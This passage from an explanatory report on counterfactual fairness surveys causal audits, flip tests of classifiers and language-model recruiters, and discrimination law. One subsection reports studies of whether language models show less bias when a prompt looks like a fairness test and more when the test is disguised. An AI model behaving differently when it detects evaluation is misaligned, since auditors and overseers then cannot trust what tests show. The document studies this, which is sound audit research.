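Hidden causes can make the ranges too wide to be useful. Wu and colleagues also created artificial data in which a hidden variable influenced the others, and every range for that data was 100 points wide. In one case the true effect was 15 points and the range ran from −45 to 55. A hidden cause can make the members of two groups differ in any way, so the results of one group cannot be used to infer how members of the other would have fared.

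Even when some causes are hidden, records can sometimes refute a claim of fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows this for the claim that sex affected admission only through department choice. If the claim is true, an applicant's sex would not change whether a given department admitted them. Then, provided that sex is unrelated to people's background, the share of all men who both applied to that department and got in, plus the share of all women who both applied there and did not get in, cannot exceed 100 percent. The same holds with the sexes swapped.

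In the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments, the highest such total is about 26 percent, for department C. Berkeley passes easily, but almost any university would, because failing would require one department to attract more than half of the applicants of one sex.

### Making predictions that suit several models

A designer who cannot tell which model is right might try to be fair under all of them. In the two-coin example, a score that is fair under the no-effect model must be the same for an employed member of group 0 and an employed member of group 1. Under the reversal model, it must be the same for an employed member of group 0 and an unemployed member of group 1. A score that meets both requirements has to be the same for everyone.

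*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) shows that the problem is general, and that only constant predictions are exactly fair under every possible model. The paper therefore requires only that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, a prediction changes by no more than a small amount ε when a person's group changes. During training, its method penalises a classifier for exceeding ε under any model on a given list.

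Russell and colleagues tested this on the law school data with the two models behind Fair K and Fair Add. Prediction errors grew as they tightened ε. On the COMPAS data, they used two models that differed in some of their arrows, and required the limit to hold for 95 percent of people under both. Even with a small δ, their classifiers predicted reoffending clearly better than guessing the same outcome for everyone.

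They considered averaging over the models instead, but a prediction that is fair on average could still be very unfair under the true model. Their own method protects people only if the list includes a model close to the truth. It limits how much an applicant's group could have worsened her prediction, but it leaves open whether her complaint is true.

### Wrong arrows and hidden causes

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, by Davi Valério and colleagues, measures how much an audit depends on its graph. Software generates many graphs that fit the data and follow the auditor's rules, and the auditor repeats the audit with each one. On artificial data, with a rule that no other variable could affect the group, the audit estimated that nearly 60 percent of unfavourable predictions would have switched. When the auditor instead banned the arrow from group to one feature, the estimate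 fell below 1 percent and its range became much narrower. But that range covers only the graphs that the ban allows, so if the banned arrow exists in reality, the estimate is wrong despite its narrow range.

Valério and colleagues trained three classifiers on the COMPAS records without using race. Assuming no hidden variables, they estimated that between 28 and 39 percent of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend would have received a more favorable prediction if they had been white.

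Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, allowed for hidden variables and examined the actual COMPAS scores from the same county. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than other defendants to get a high score. But the inferred graph contained no causal path from race to the score, so race had no counterfactual effect and the whole gap counted as spurious.

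The two teams studied different predictions, but they also explain the link between race and criminal records differently. Valério and colleagues treat it as an effect of race in their graphs. Rho and colleagues attribute it to hidden causes in theirs, and give a defendant's zip code as an example. But race may well have affected where a defendant's family could live. If so, the zip code is a mediator and a complaint about race could be true. Rho and colleagues argue that the spurious effect should count as unfair, because nobody knows all its causes.

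Their method was more informative about sex. Among women with a misdemeanour charge and at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 8 to 47 percentage points. Among women with a felony charge and more than two prior offences, it would have lowered the chance by 2 to 41 points. For the other two combinations of charge and record, the ranges included zero. So data can sometimes show the direction of an effect but not its size.

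A compromise is to assume that hidden causes exist but are not too strong. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) does this with 1,000 German credit records. Its measure of causal harm stayed at or above 0.172 for every strength of hidden cause it considered. A bank could not dismiss that finding by pointing to a hidden cause within that range, but a stronger one might still overturn it.

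### The dispute over demographic parity

Counterfactuals are so hard to check that a simpler substitute would be useful. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions in each group, which anyone can check by counting. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it is largely equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

Fawkes and colleagues also proved one direction of the argument, namely that if people's background variables are unrelated to their group, a counterfactually fair predictor must have equal rates. On that assumption, unequal rates show that a predictor is not counterfactually fair.

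The other direction is the controversial one. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor with equal rates and treat its prediction as the background variable. Changing someone's group then cannot change the prediction about her, because background variables stay fixed by definition. They acknowledge that the argument relies on their freedom to "build a causal model of our choice".

That freedom matters in the two-coin example. The bank lends to half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's construction amounts to choosing the no-effect model, under which the bank is fair. But if employers follow the reversal model, every applicant's result depends on her group, even though the rates are equal.

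Silva objects on these grounds, using an example with normally distributed scores. Suppose a college admits the top tenth of each group, so admission rates are equal. If every applicant would have ranked just as high in the other group, the policy is counterfactually fair. But if applicants' actual and counterfactual scores have a correlation of only 0.5, an applicant at the 90th percentile of her group would have had an even chance of ranking below the 74th percentile in the other. The records determine the average and spread of each group's scores, but they don't determine that correlation. Silva is right that Rosenblatt and Witter's proof shows only that a predictor is fair under some model, while an applicant wants to know whether it is fair under the true one.

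Rosenblatt and Witter also found that two simple methods, which rescale predictions within each group, beat three existing methods on fairness, accuracy and speed. The simple methods keep people in the same order within each group, which makes the results easier to explain. Silva replies that one of the three existing methods merely left out the protected attributes, an approach that counterfactual fairness was meant to replace.

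*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, by Jacy Reese Anthis and Victor Veitch, shows that whether counting outcomes by group can replace a counterfactual test depends on how the records became biased.

| Source of bias | Example | Counterfactual fairness coincides with |
|---|---|---|
| Group affects the recorded label | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
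| Group and the true label affect who appears in the data | Illness and wealth both make a lab test more likely | Equal error rates |
| Group and other features affect who appears in the data | A bank has repayment records only for its own customers | Calibration |

These results require that no effects cancel out exactly. The reversal model breaks this condition, because group membership helps some people exactly as often as it harms others, so Anthis and Veitch do not contradict Silva. Exact cancellation is probably rare. More seriously, the results also require that the group not change the underlying fact, so the shortcuts apply only where changed-fact complaints cannot arise. An auditor also has to know which row of the table describes her data, which is itself a causal question.

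### When the label is not the fact

Even a perfect causal model of the records could misclassify a complaint if the recorded label differs from the underlying fact. Take some invented figures for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people released from prison. Police later rearrest 240 of the Black people and 120 of the white people. Two explanations fit equally well:

| | Unequal policing | Unequal conduct |
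|---|---|---|
| Black people who reoffend | 400 | 480 |
| Share of them rearrested | 60% | 50% |
| White people who reoffend | 400 | 240 |
| Share of them rearrested | 30% | 50% |
| Rearrests on record | 240 Black, 120 white | 240 Black, 120 white |

Suppose a tool predicts rearrest perfectly, and everyone it flags gets stricter supervision. If no hidden causes link race to rearrest, at least 120 of the 240 flagged Black people can truthfully say the tool would not have flagged them had they been white.

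If unequal policing is the explanation and race changes nobody's conduct, these people would have reoffended whether they were Black or white, so they have unchanged-fact complaints. They are like the defendants whom accurate witnesses accuse only if they are Black. If unequal conduct is the explanation, and police would treat each offence the same way whoever committed it, these people would not have reoffended had they been white, so they have changed-fact complaints and perhaps past-injustice complaints too.

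An auditor who treats rearrest as the underlying fact records a changed-fact complaint in both cases. If she agrees with Di Bello and colleagues about such complaints, she will dismiss it, even when only police behavior would have changed. She will also find no errors in either group, although under unequal policing the tool, measured against conduct, misses 40 percent of the Black people who reoffend and 70 percent of the white people who do.

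Rearrest records can also hide a real difference in conduct. If 200 Black people and 400 white people reoffended, and police caught 60 percent of the Black reoffenders and 30 percent of the white ones, the records would show 120 rearrests in each group.

To choose between the explanations, researchers have to measure conduct without relying on the police. They could interview 400 people from each group anonymously. About 160 people in each group should report an offence if the policing is unequal, compared with about 192 Black people and 96 white people if the conduct is unequal. One group might be less willing to admit offences, which would make the results misleading, so it would help to compare their answers with crimes reported by victims. This is easier in medicine, where a hospital can test a random sample of patients regardless of their previous access to care.

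This evidence would correct the rates for each group but would not reveal which individuals had escaped arrest. It could still change how we judge a classifier. Anthis and Veitch corrupted some of the labels for one group in a census dataset and trained a counterfactually fair classifier on the result. It matched fewer of the corrupted labels than an ordinary classifier did (77 percent against 83) but more of the correct ones (82 percent against 80). The fair classifier seemed less accurate only when it was tested on labels containing the bias it was meant to remove.

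### When the decision changes the fact

A decision can also change the outcome later used to judge it. A detained defendant cannot commit a burglary outside, so a correct forecast that he would commit one if released may look like a false alarm. Prison can also cause the offence that a tool predicted. *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (Blandin and Kash, 2021) discusses "backlash" individuals, who reoffend only if a court imprisons them.

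Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups. In each group, 50 will not reoffend whether or not they are imprisoned, and 50 are backlash individuals. A tool flags the backlash individuals in group 1 but not those in group 0, and judges imprison everyone it flags. The 50 people they imprison reoffend after their release and nobody else does, so every prediction the tool made matches the recorded outcomes.

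Each of the 50 can truthfully say that he would have stayed free in the other group. His complaint is much closer to an unchanged-fact complaint, because he was the same in both worlds at the time of the decision. The record makes it look like a changed-fact complaint because he would not have reoffended in the other group, but the judge's response to the tool produced that difference. He would be right to object if the court used his later offence to justify the prediction.

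Blandin and Kash therefore define who is qualified by what could have happened. A defendant is qualified if some decision would have turned out well for both him and the court, which here means release without a new offence. Their criterion requires

P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A = 0) = P(W ≥ τ | Γ = 1, A = 1),

where W measures how well the defendant fares, τ is the lowest acceptable level, and Γ = 1 marks the people who are qualified. All 100 defendants in each group are qualified, but judges release all of them in group 0 and only 50 in group 1. The criterion therefore detects the unfairness that the recorded error rates hide.

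To apply this test, a court needs to know what defendants would have done after a different decision. It could learn something about this by releasing some borderline defendants at random, or by comparing defendants randomly assigned to lenient and strict judges. A bank could similarly lend to a few applicants it would normally refuse. These comparisons give average effects, but they cannot identify the backlash individuals, who would reoffend only if imprisoned. If half of the released defendants and half of the imprisoned ones reoffend, prison may have changed nobody's conduct, or it may have led half of the defendants to reoffend and stopped the other half from doing so.

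## What tests on working classifiers and language models detect

An auditor can rarely tell from records alone what would have happened to an applicant if they had belonged to another group. If she can run the classifier, she can answer the easier question of whether its output changes when she changes an input. Most audits of working systems work this way.

### Running an attribute-flip test

An auditor could test a résumé screener like this:

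1. Write an application and make two copies that differ only in the stated group, or in a name that signals it.
2. Give each copy to the screener separately, with the same job advertisement and settings.
3. Record whether the two decisions differ.
4. Repeat with many applications, and count the mismatched pairs in each direction.

Suppose the screener accepts only the white applicant in 60 of 1,000 pairs and only the Black applicant in 40. The decision changes in 10 percent of pairs, but the acceptance rate for white applicants is only 2 percentage points higher. Many audits report mainly the difference in acceptance rates, which would be zero if the counts were 50 and 50.

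To check whether an imbalance could be chance, auditors often use McNemar's test. With b mismatches in one direction and c in the other, they compute

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here the result is 19²/100, or 3.61. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, so a split of 60 to 40 is not quite convincing evidence that the screener favours white applicants.

If the screener always gives the same output for the same input, one mismatched pair proves that the changed entry affected the decision for that applicant. The qualifications are the same in both copies, so a rejected applicant with that file would normally have an unchanged-fact complaint. Language models sometimes give different outputs for the same prompt, so an auditor who tests one should also submit identical copies and measure how often their outputs differ.

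A decision that changes with the applicant's name is weaker evidence of group bias than one that changes with the applicant's stated group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, warn that names also suggest social class and how foreign someone is. A name can hint at age, because names go in and out of fashion, and an unfamiliar surname may make an employer wonder whether the applicant needs a work permit. Stating the applicant's age, schooling and right to work in both copies of the application removes some of this ambiguity. Auditors can also swap names within a group. If replacing one white name with another changes as many decisions as replacing it with a Black name, the screener is probably reacting to something other than race.

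If changing an entry leaves the decision the same, the auditor learns only that the entry made no difference given the rest of the file. A screener that rejects everyone from a historically Black college would pass the test, because both copies of the file list the same college. The exam cutoff would also pass, even though the applicant missed it because her group membership had lowered her score.

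### Comparing a complainant with two sets of neighbours

Situation testing uses past decisions instead of invented applications. When a bank has refused a woman's application, the test compares the women most similar to her with the men most similar to her. If the bank refused more of the women, she may have a case. But if being a woman lowered her salary, men on the same salary are the wrong comparison, for the same reason that the flip test was wrong about the exam applicant.

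Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, therefore choose the men differently. In their example the woman earns $35,000 and has $7,048 in her account. According to their causal model, as a man she would have earned $50,796 and had $13,852. The method then works as follows:

1. Find the k women whose salaries and balances are closest to hers. These are the control group.
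2. Find the k men whose salaries and balances are closest to those of her male counterpart. These are the test group.
3. Subtract the share of the test group that the bank refused from the share of the control group that it refused.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference, and check whether it excludes zero.

"Closest" means that the differences in salary and balance, each divided by the range of that feature in the data, have the smallest average. If p_c and p_t are the refusal rates in the control and test groups, the lower limit of a one-sided 95 percent interval is

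p_c − p_t − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k].

This formula comes from Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), an expanded paper with the same main title. The 2023 paper printed a minus sign inside the root by mistake. For one woman in their data, the bank refused 9 of 16 people in the control group and none of 16 in the test group. The difference is 56 percentage points, with a lower limit of 36, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

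The decisions in both of Alvarez and Ruggieri's datasets come from rules written by researchers, not from a real institution. The first dataset has 5,000 artificial loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, and approves a loan when salary plus five times the balance exceeds $225,000. The second uses the law school survey that Kusner and colleagues analysed, with an admission rule that Alvarez and Ruggieri based on the entry requirements of a top law school. The table shows how many people each method flagged with k = 15.

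| Method | Loans: women | Law school: non-white applicants | Law school: women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 (3.2%) | 33 (0.9%) | 77 (0.8%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, neighbours only | 288 (16.8%) | 256 (7.3%) | 78 (0.8%) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (22.0%) | 231 (6.6%) | 56 (0.6%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, including the complainant and her counterpart | 420 (24.5%) | 286 (8.2%) | 99 (1.0%) |

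The new method flags many more people than ordinary situation testing in the first two columns but only one more in the third, where sex has little effect on grades and test scores. The extra cases therefore depend on the causal model. If the model exaggerated how much being a woman lowers salaries, the method would flag too many women. Alvarez and Ruggieri leave the choice of model to the people in a dispute, who must agree on one, and accept that several models might fit.

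### Passing one test and failing the other

In the loan data, the method that includes the complainant flagged 44 women whose decisions were counterfactually fair. These were borderline cases. The cutoff on the bank's scale is $225,000, and the women's control groups averaged about $227,000, while their test groups averaged about $260,000. A woman just above the cutoff gets her loan, and so does her male counterpart, but the bank refuses some of the women similar to her and none of the men similar to him.

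Alvarez and Ruggieri call this individual discrimination, a slightly misleading name. Their averages show no refusals in the test groups of these 44 women, so the bank would have accepted all of their counterparts. It must also have accepted the women themselves, because they passed the counterfactual fairness test. None of them can complain about her own result, but the method has found a risk to women like them.

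Conversely, 135 of the 376 women whose result would have changed did not have a statistically significant difference between their two groups. The bank refused one of them along with all 15 of her female neighbours. It also refused all 15 of the men near her counterpart, and would have accepted only the counterpart. If the causal model is right, her complaint is true, and since the bank's rule involves no chance, the lack of significance doesn't cast doubt on it. Alvarez and Ruggieri want many comparisons because courts look for a pattern, but her complaint is only about what would have happened to her had she been a man.

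The result also depends on the size of the groups. In the loan data, the neighbours-only version flags 288 women when each group has 15 neighbours and 534 when each has 250. As the groups grow, they include people very unlike the complainant, and the comparison approaches the overall gap between women and men.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested for race and sex together. Among non-white women in the law school data, the neighbours-only version flagged 8 when it had to find both race discrimination and sex discrimination separately, and 130 when it treated non-white women as a single group. Race mattered far more than sex for the women whom only the second approach flagged. The average refusal rates were 93 and 23 percent in the comparison by race, but 96 and 94 percent in the comparison by sex. Requiring proof of both would have dismissed these women's complaints because sex alone made little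 difference.

### Swapping identity words in a text

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) ran flip tests on a classifier that detects toxic comments on websites. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 percent chance. An earlier study had traced such errors to training data in which words like "gay" appeared unusually often in toxic comments.

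Garg and colleagues trained their classifiers on Wikipedia comments, swapped identity words in other comments, and averaged the absolute changes in the toxicity score. Swapping among 35 such words in short, harmless comments changed the original classifier's score by 14 percentage points on average. One of several remedies they tried replaced every listed identity word with the same placeholder, which reduced the average change to zero. Another penalised the classifier during training whenever a swap changed its score, and the strongest penalty reduced the average change to 0.2 points.

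The placeholder version passed the flip test because it gave both sentences a 61 percent chance of being toxic. It had reduced the error about gay people but extended it to straight people. The penalised version did much better, giving both sentences 14 percent, but the flip test scores these two outcomes the same. The improvement also did not carry over well to 12 identity words that the researchers had kept out of training. Swapping those words changed the original version's score by 9.1 points, the placeholder version's by 9.0 and the penalised version's by 7.6.

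A classifier's score should sometimes change when the identity word in a sentence changes. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight". Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and warn that equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group. They compared the most strongly penalised version of the classifier with the original on toxic comments that mentioned identity words. The penalised version missed 83 comments that the original had caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. It caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric.

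Penalising changes only in harmless comments was meant to avoid the problem, since asymmetry should be rarer there. But it also cut the average change in toxic comments from 24 points to 3. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the identity words as near-synonyms everywhere.

### Language models as recruiters

Names in job applications are an easier case, since a name should not affect whether someone can do the job. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on entry-level jobs from real advertisements. Each model had to act as a hiring manager and, given the employer, job title, location, date and one applicant's profile, answer in one word whether to offer a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed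 in sex.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, returned a yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names, compared with a 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment found among human recruiters at Fortune 500 companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white names. The table shows six of the models, with "none" where the gap was not statistically significant.

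| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 points, favouring white names | 1.92 points, favouring men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 5.80 points, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points, favouring Black names | 2.12 points, favouring women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 points, favouring Black names | None |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 points, favouring Black names | 0.18 points, favouring women |
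| GPT-5.4-mini | None | None |

Gao and colleagues suggest that companies overcorrected when they trained the older bias out of their models, and have since moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but only one model represents the older generation. The results also varied a lot between models from the same company. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest gap by race in the study, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B showed no significant gap. An employer therefore can't rely on an audit of one model when it switches to another, even from the same maker.

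The averages also leave out many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs. Its overall gap implies that it accepted only the Black applicant in about 2,180 of them and only the white applicant in about 1,460. Describing the model as favouring Black applicants is accurate but leaves out those 1,460 pairs. Even the later model with the fewest mismatches had 547. Some of these changes may come from particular names rather than race, so it is useful to swap names within a racial group as well.

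### Whether a more realistic test changes the result

A model might behave better when a prompt looks like a test of bias. In a 2026 study of charitable aid, Lukk found that language models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of these claimants when ranking requests side by side. The disparities were several times larger when Lukk disguised the purpose of the test.

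Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at a time. In the obvious version of the ranking task, the four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races. In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race had strong and weak applications equally often.

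None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups found a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Applications with Black names received ratings about 0.05 points higher, which was not significant after that correction. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, and the interval around it included zero.

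In the obvious ranking task, the models always ranked the four applicants equally. They did the same when four applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties need not have been good behaviour for the auditor's benefit. The prompt allowed ties, and a tie is the sensible answer for applications with the same content. When the researchers asked the models what the requests were for, 89 percent of the answers about the obvious requests mentioned a test of fairness or bias, compared with 2 percent for the disguised requests. The disguise therefore seems to have worked, yet the models still showed no detectable racial preference.

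How much this rules out depends on how small an effect the audit could have detected. To measure that, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. They recovered a planted difference of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. After collecting more hiring data, they could rule out a racial penalty above 0.052 positions, smaller than the 0.067 that Lukk had reported. They could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage. So a more realistic test did not reveal hidden bias in hiring, but the question remains open in lending and triage. In all their main tests, they asked the models for bare numbers, with reasoning switched off where possible, which still differs from how an employer might use them.

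Applicants listed first in the prompt gained 0.11 positions, at least as much as the largest difference the researchers measured between groups. In the part of the study that reworded the instructions, the Black names happened to get weaker applications and did worse by 0.32 points. The difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

Employers may also ask a model to summarise applications instead of judging them. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of résumés with different names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied subtly with the name, mostly at the extremes. In a simulation where another model judged applicants from the summaries, this variation made decisions less stable in both directions without consistently harming one group.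 An audit that measures only the average gap could miss this instability, as it would miss most of the mismatched pairs from Llama-3.1-8B.

### When the answer should change

In medicine, a patient's sex often matters. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin falls below 13 grams per decilitre in a man, or below 12 in a woman who is not pregnant, so a reading of 12.5 indicates anaemia only in the man. But sex can be irrelevant to whether a patient with chest pain needs emergency care. Suppose a man and a woman have symptoms and test results that call for emergency care in either sex, and a model sends only the man to hospital. The table shows the results a flip test would give for three models.

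| Model's behaviour | Woman | Man | Flip test | Compared with the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses separate haemoglobin thresholds for a reading of 12.5 | Not anaemic | Anaemic | Answer changed | Right for both |
| Uses a threshold of 13 for everyone | Anaemic | Anaemic | No change | Wrong for the woman |
| Sends only the man with chest pain to hospital | Stay at home | Hospital | Answer changed | Wrong for the woman |

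The first and third models fail the flip test, and the second passes. Only someone who already knows the right answers can tell that the first model is correct. A full counterfactual test might pass the first model, because a woman with a reading of 12.5 would probably have had a higher reading as a man, and so would not have been anaemic in either case.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found the same problem in 32 of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed, where the ideal model treats all groups alike. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions, in which half require the model to distinguish between groups and half require it not to. One question asks which a shop with a no-hats rule might refuse to allow at an interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious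 practice. Four sets test facts of this kind, and four depend on value judgements, such as which groups deserve extra help to enter an occupation.

Wang and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Let A be the number of questions on which the model correctly picks out a group, N the number on which it should pick one out, and W the number on which it picks one out but should have treated both groups alike.

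- Difference awareness is A / N.
- Contextual awareness is A / (A + W).

A model that always treats groups alike scores zero on difference awareness. A model that picks out a group in every question, and picks the right one whenever there is one, scores 100 percent on difference awareness and 50 percent on contextual awareness.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 95 percent on two established bias tests but rarely above 75 percent on either new measure. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. After that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it.

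*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the value-based half of the test on ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. On the questions about help to enter an occupation, Luna picked out the right group in 77 percent of the cases where it should have picked one out. The average fell to 25 percent when the researchers made it answer again, using two follow-ups that asked it to avoid bias and one that only repeated the question.

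Zhang and colleagues think that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler, so they asked each model to decide whether group membership mattered before it answered. Luna's difference awareness on the occupation questions rose to 90 percent, but its overall accuracy fell from 60 to 52 percent. It decided that group membership mattered in 97 percent of the questions, when it mattered in only half. By these figures, Luna wrongly singled out a group in about 860 of the 1,000 questions that called for equal treatment, up from about 560. For Luna, at least, the extra step mostly replaced one default with another. When the researchers told it which questions called for a distinction, its accuracy rose to 86 percent.

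Someone still has to decide which questions those are. The answers about headwear come from employment law, but the answers about occupations assume that underrepresented groups should get extra help. A person who rejects affirmative action would mark many of Luna's "correct" answers as unfair discrimination. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that users choose the question sets that fit their own values.

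## How discrimination law sorts these complaints

American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer or lender treats someone worse because of her group. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that does not refer to group excludes a larger share of one group than another without a good enough reason.

### Changing one thing at a time

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against anyone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. It applied but-for causation, under which a fact is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Court wrote that to find such a cause, we "change one thing at a time and see if the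 outcome changes".

Suppose an employer fires anyone it knows to be gay. The Court and the employers chose different comparisons for a gay man:

| Employee | Result | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Man attracted to men | Fired | |
| Woman attracted to men | Keeps her job | Attraction to men (the Court's comparison) |
| Woman attracted to women | Fired | Sexual orientation (the employers' comparison) |

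The employers argued that sex made no difference, because a lesbian would have lost her job too. The Court replied that an employer who fires both a gay man and a lesbian discriminates because of sex twice. Both sides agreed about what the employer would have done to each person but disagreed about what to hold fixed in the comparison, much as auditors disagree about which variables to permit.

The Court also considered an application form with a single box for anyone who is Black or Catholic. As OnLabor's *Opinion Summary* explains, an employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box may never learn an applicant's race or religion, but the rejection still depends on one or the other. The same reasoning would apply to the bank that hides each applicant's sex in the last digit of their salary, but not to the use of an ordinary zip code, which anyone can define without mentioning race.

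A but-for cause need not be the only cause. Ana, the applicant with the prejudiced recruiter, would not have been refused if she had spoken Spanish but not been Hispanic, so her ethnicity is a but-for cause of the refusal when we keep her Spanish the same. She would still have been refused if she had not been Hispanic and had never learned Spanish.

Taken literally, but-for causation would also cover effects that pass through mediators. If the loan applicant whom prejudiced employers left without work had belonged to the other group, she would have had a job and therefore a loan. But disparate treatment also requires intent, and the bank refuses everyone without a job. Even if the bank knew that this rule excludes more of her group, that would not establish intent unless it adopted the rule at least partly for that reason. So disparate treatment covers roughly the cases that an attribute-flip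 test detects.

### Defending a neutral rule

Duke Power, an electricity company, required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, and so established liability for disparate impact. Congress later wrote it into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, sets out how a case now proceeds:

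1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

An employer that used SUNDIAL when RADAR predicted just as well could lose at the last step.

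In the first step, the practice must cause the gap between groups, but nobody's group has to cause the decision. Suppose an employer in the county where Muslims are younger than Christians hires only people over 30, a rule that 40 percent of Muslim applicants and 60 percent of Christian applicants meet. A 25-year-old Muslim cannot truthfully say that the employer would have hired him if he had been Christian. Yet the age rule causes the gap, so the employer has to justify the rule. Under guidelines that several federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact, and here the ratio is two-thirds. A person can therefore have a good legal claim even if his counterfactual complaint is false.

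The law also restricts the remedies. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex. An employer could not subtract ten points from group 1's exam scores, even to give an applicant the same result in both worlds. Discarding test results can also be unlawful. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact.

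In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), Nachbar separates the decision to reject an algorithm from the decision to adopt its replacement, which leaves companies some room to comply with these rules. A company that drops a poorly performing screener and builds a better one without adjusting anyone's score by race takes much less legal risk than one that alters the results.

### Comparable situations in Europe

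EU law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Under the race directive of 2000, an employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably on grounds of race than it treats, or would treat, another person in a comparable situation. It discriminates indirectly if an apparently neutral rule puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is objectively justified, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

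*Mutatis Mutandis* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) describes how such a claim proceeds. Once the complainant presents enough evidence to create a presumption of discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the defendant. In principle a defendant cannot justify direct discrimination, though the legislation has exceptions, notably for age. Courts decide case by case whether indirect discrimination is proportionate, and the law gives them no concrete guidelines. A software company therefore cannot certify one classifier as fair for every employer that might use it.

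British law is similar. Under the Equality Act 2010, a complainant's comparator may be real or hypothetical, but there must be "no material difference between the circumstances relating to each case". A bank may normally treat income as material, so in a direct discrimination claim the comparator for a woman it turns down is a man with the same income.

People claiming indirect discrimination do not have to explain what causes the disadvantage. The UK Supreme Court held this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where older and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test less often than their colleagues and nobody knew why. Claimants therefore do not need the causal model that counterfactual fairness would require, and the employer has to justify keeping the test.

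### One loan refusal, two comparators

Alvarez and Ruggieri think discrimination tests rely too heavily on comparators with identical files. They distinguish two kinds:

- The *ceteris paribus* comparator ("all else being equal") belongs to another group but has the same other features as the complainant, or nearly the same.
- The *mutatis mutandis* comparator ("with the appropriate adjustments") also differs in whatever the protected attribute affects.

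A *ceteris paribus* comparator must have a file x′ close to the complainant's file x, so that d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is the distance between two files and ε is a small tolerance. A *mutatis mutandis* comparator's file must instead be within ε of the file a causal model calculates the complainant would have had in the other group.

Suppose a bank lends only to people who earn at least $40,000, and refuses a woman who earns $36,000. According to a causal model, she would have earned $42,000 as a man, because employers in her field underpay women.

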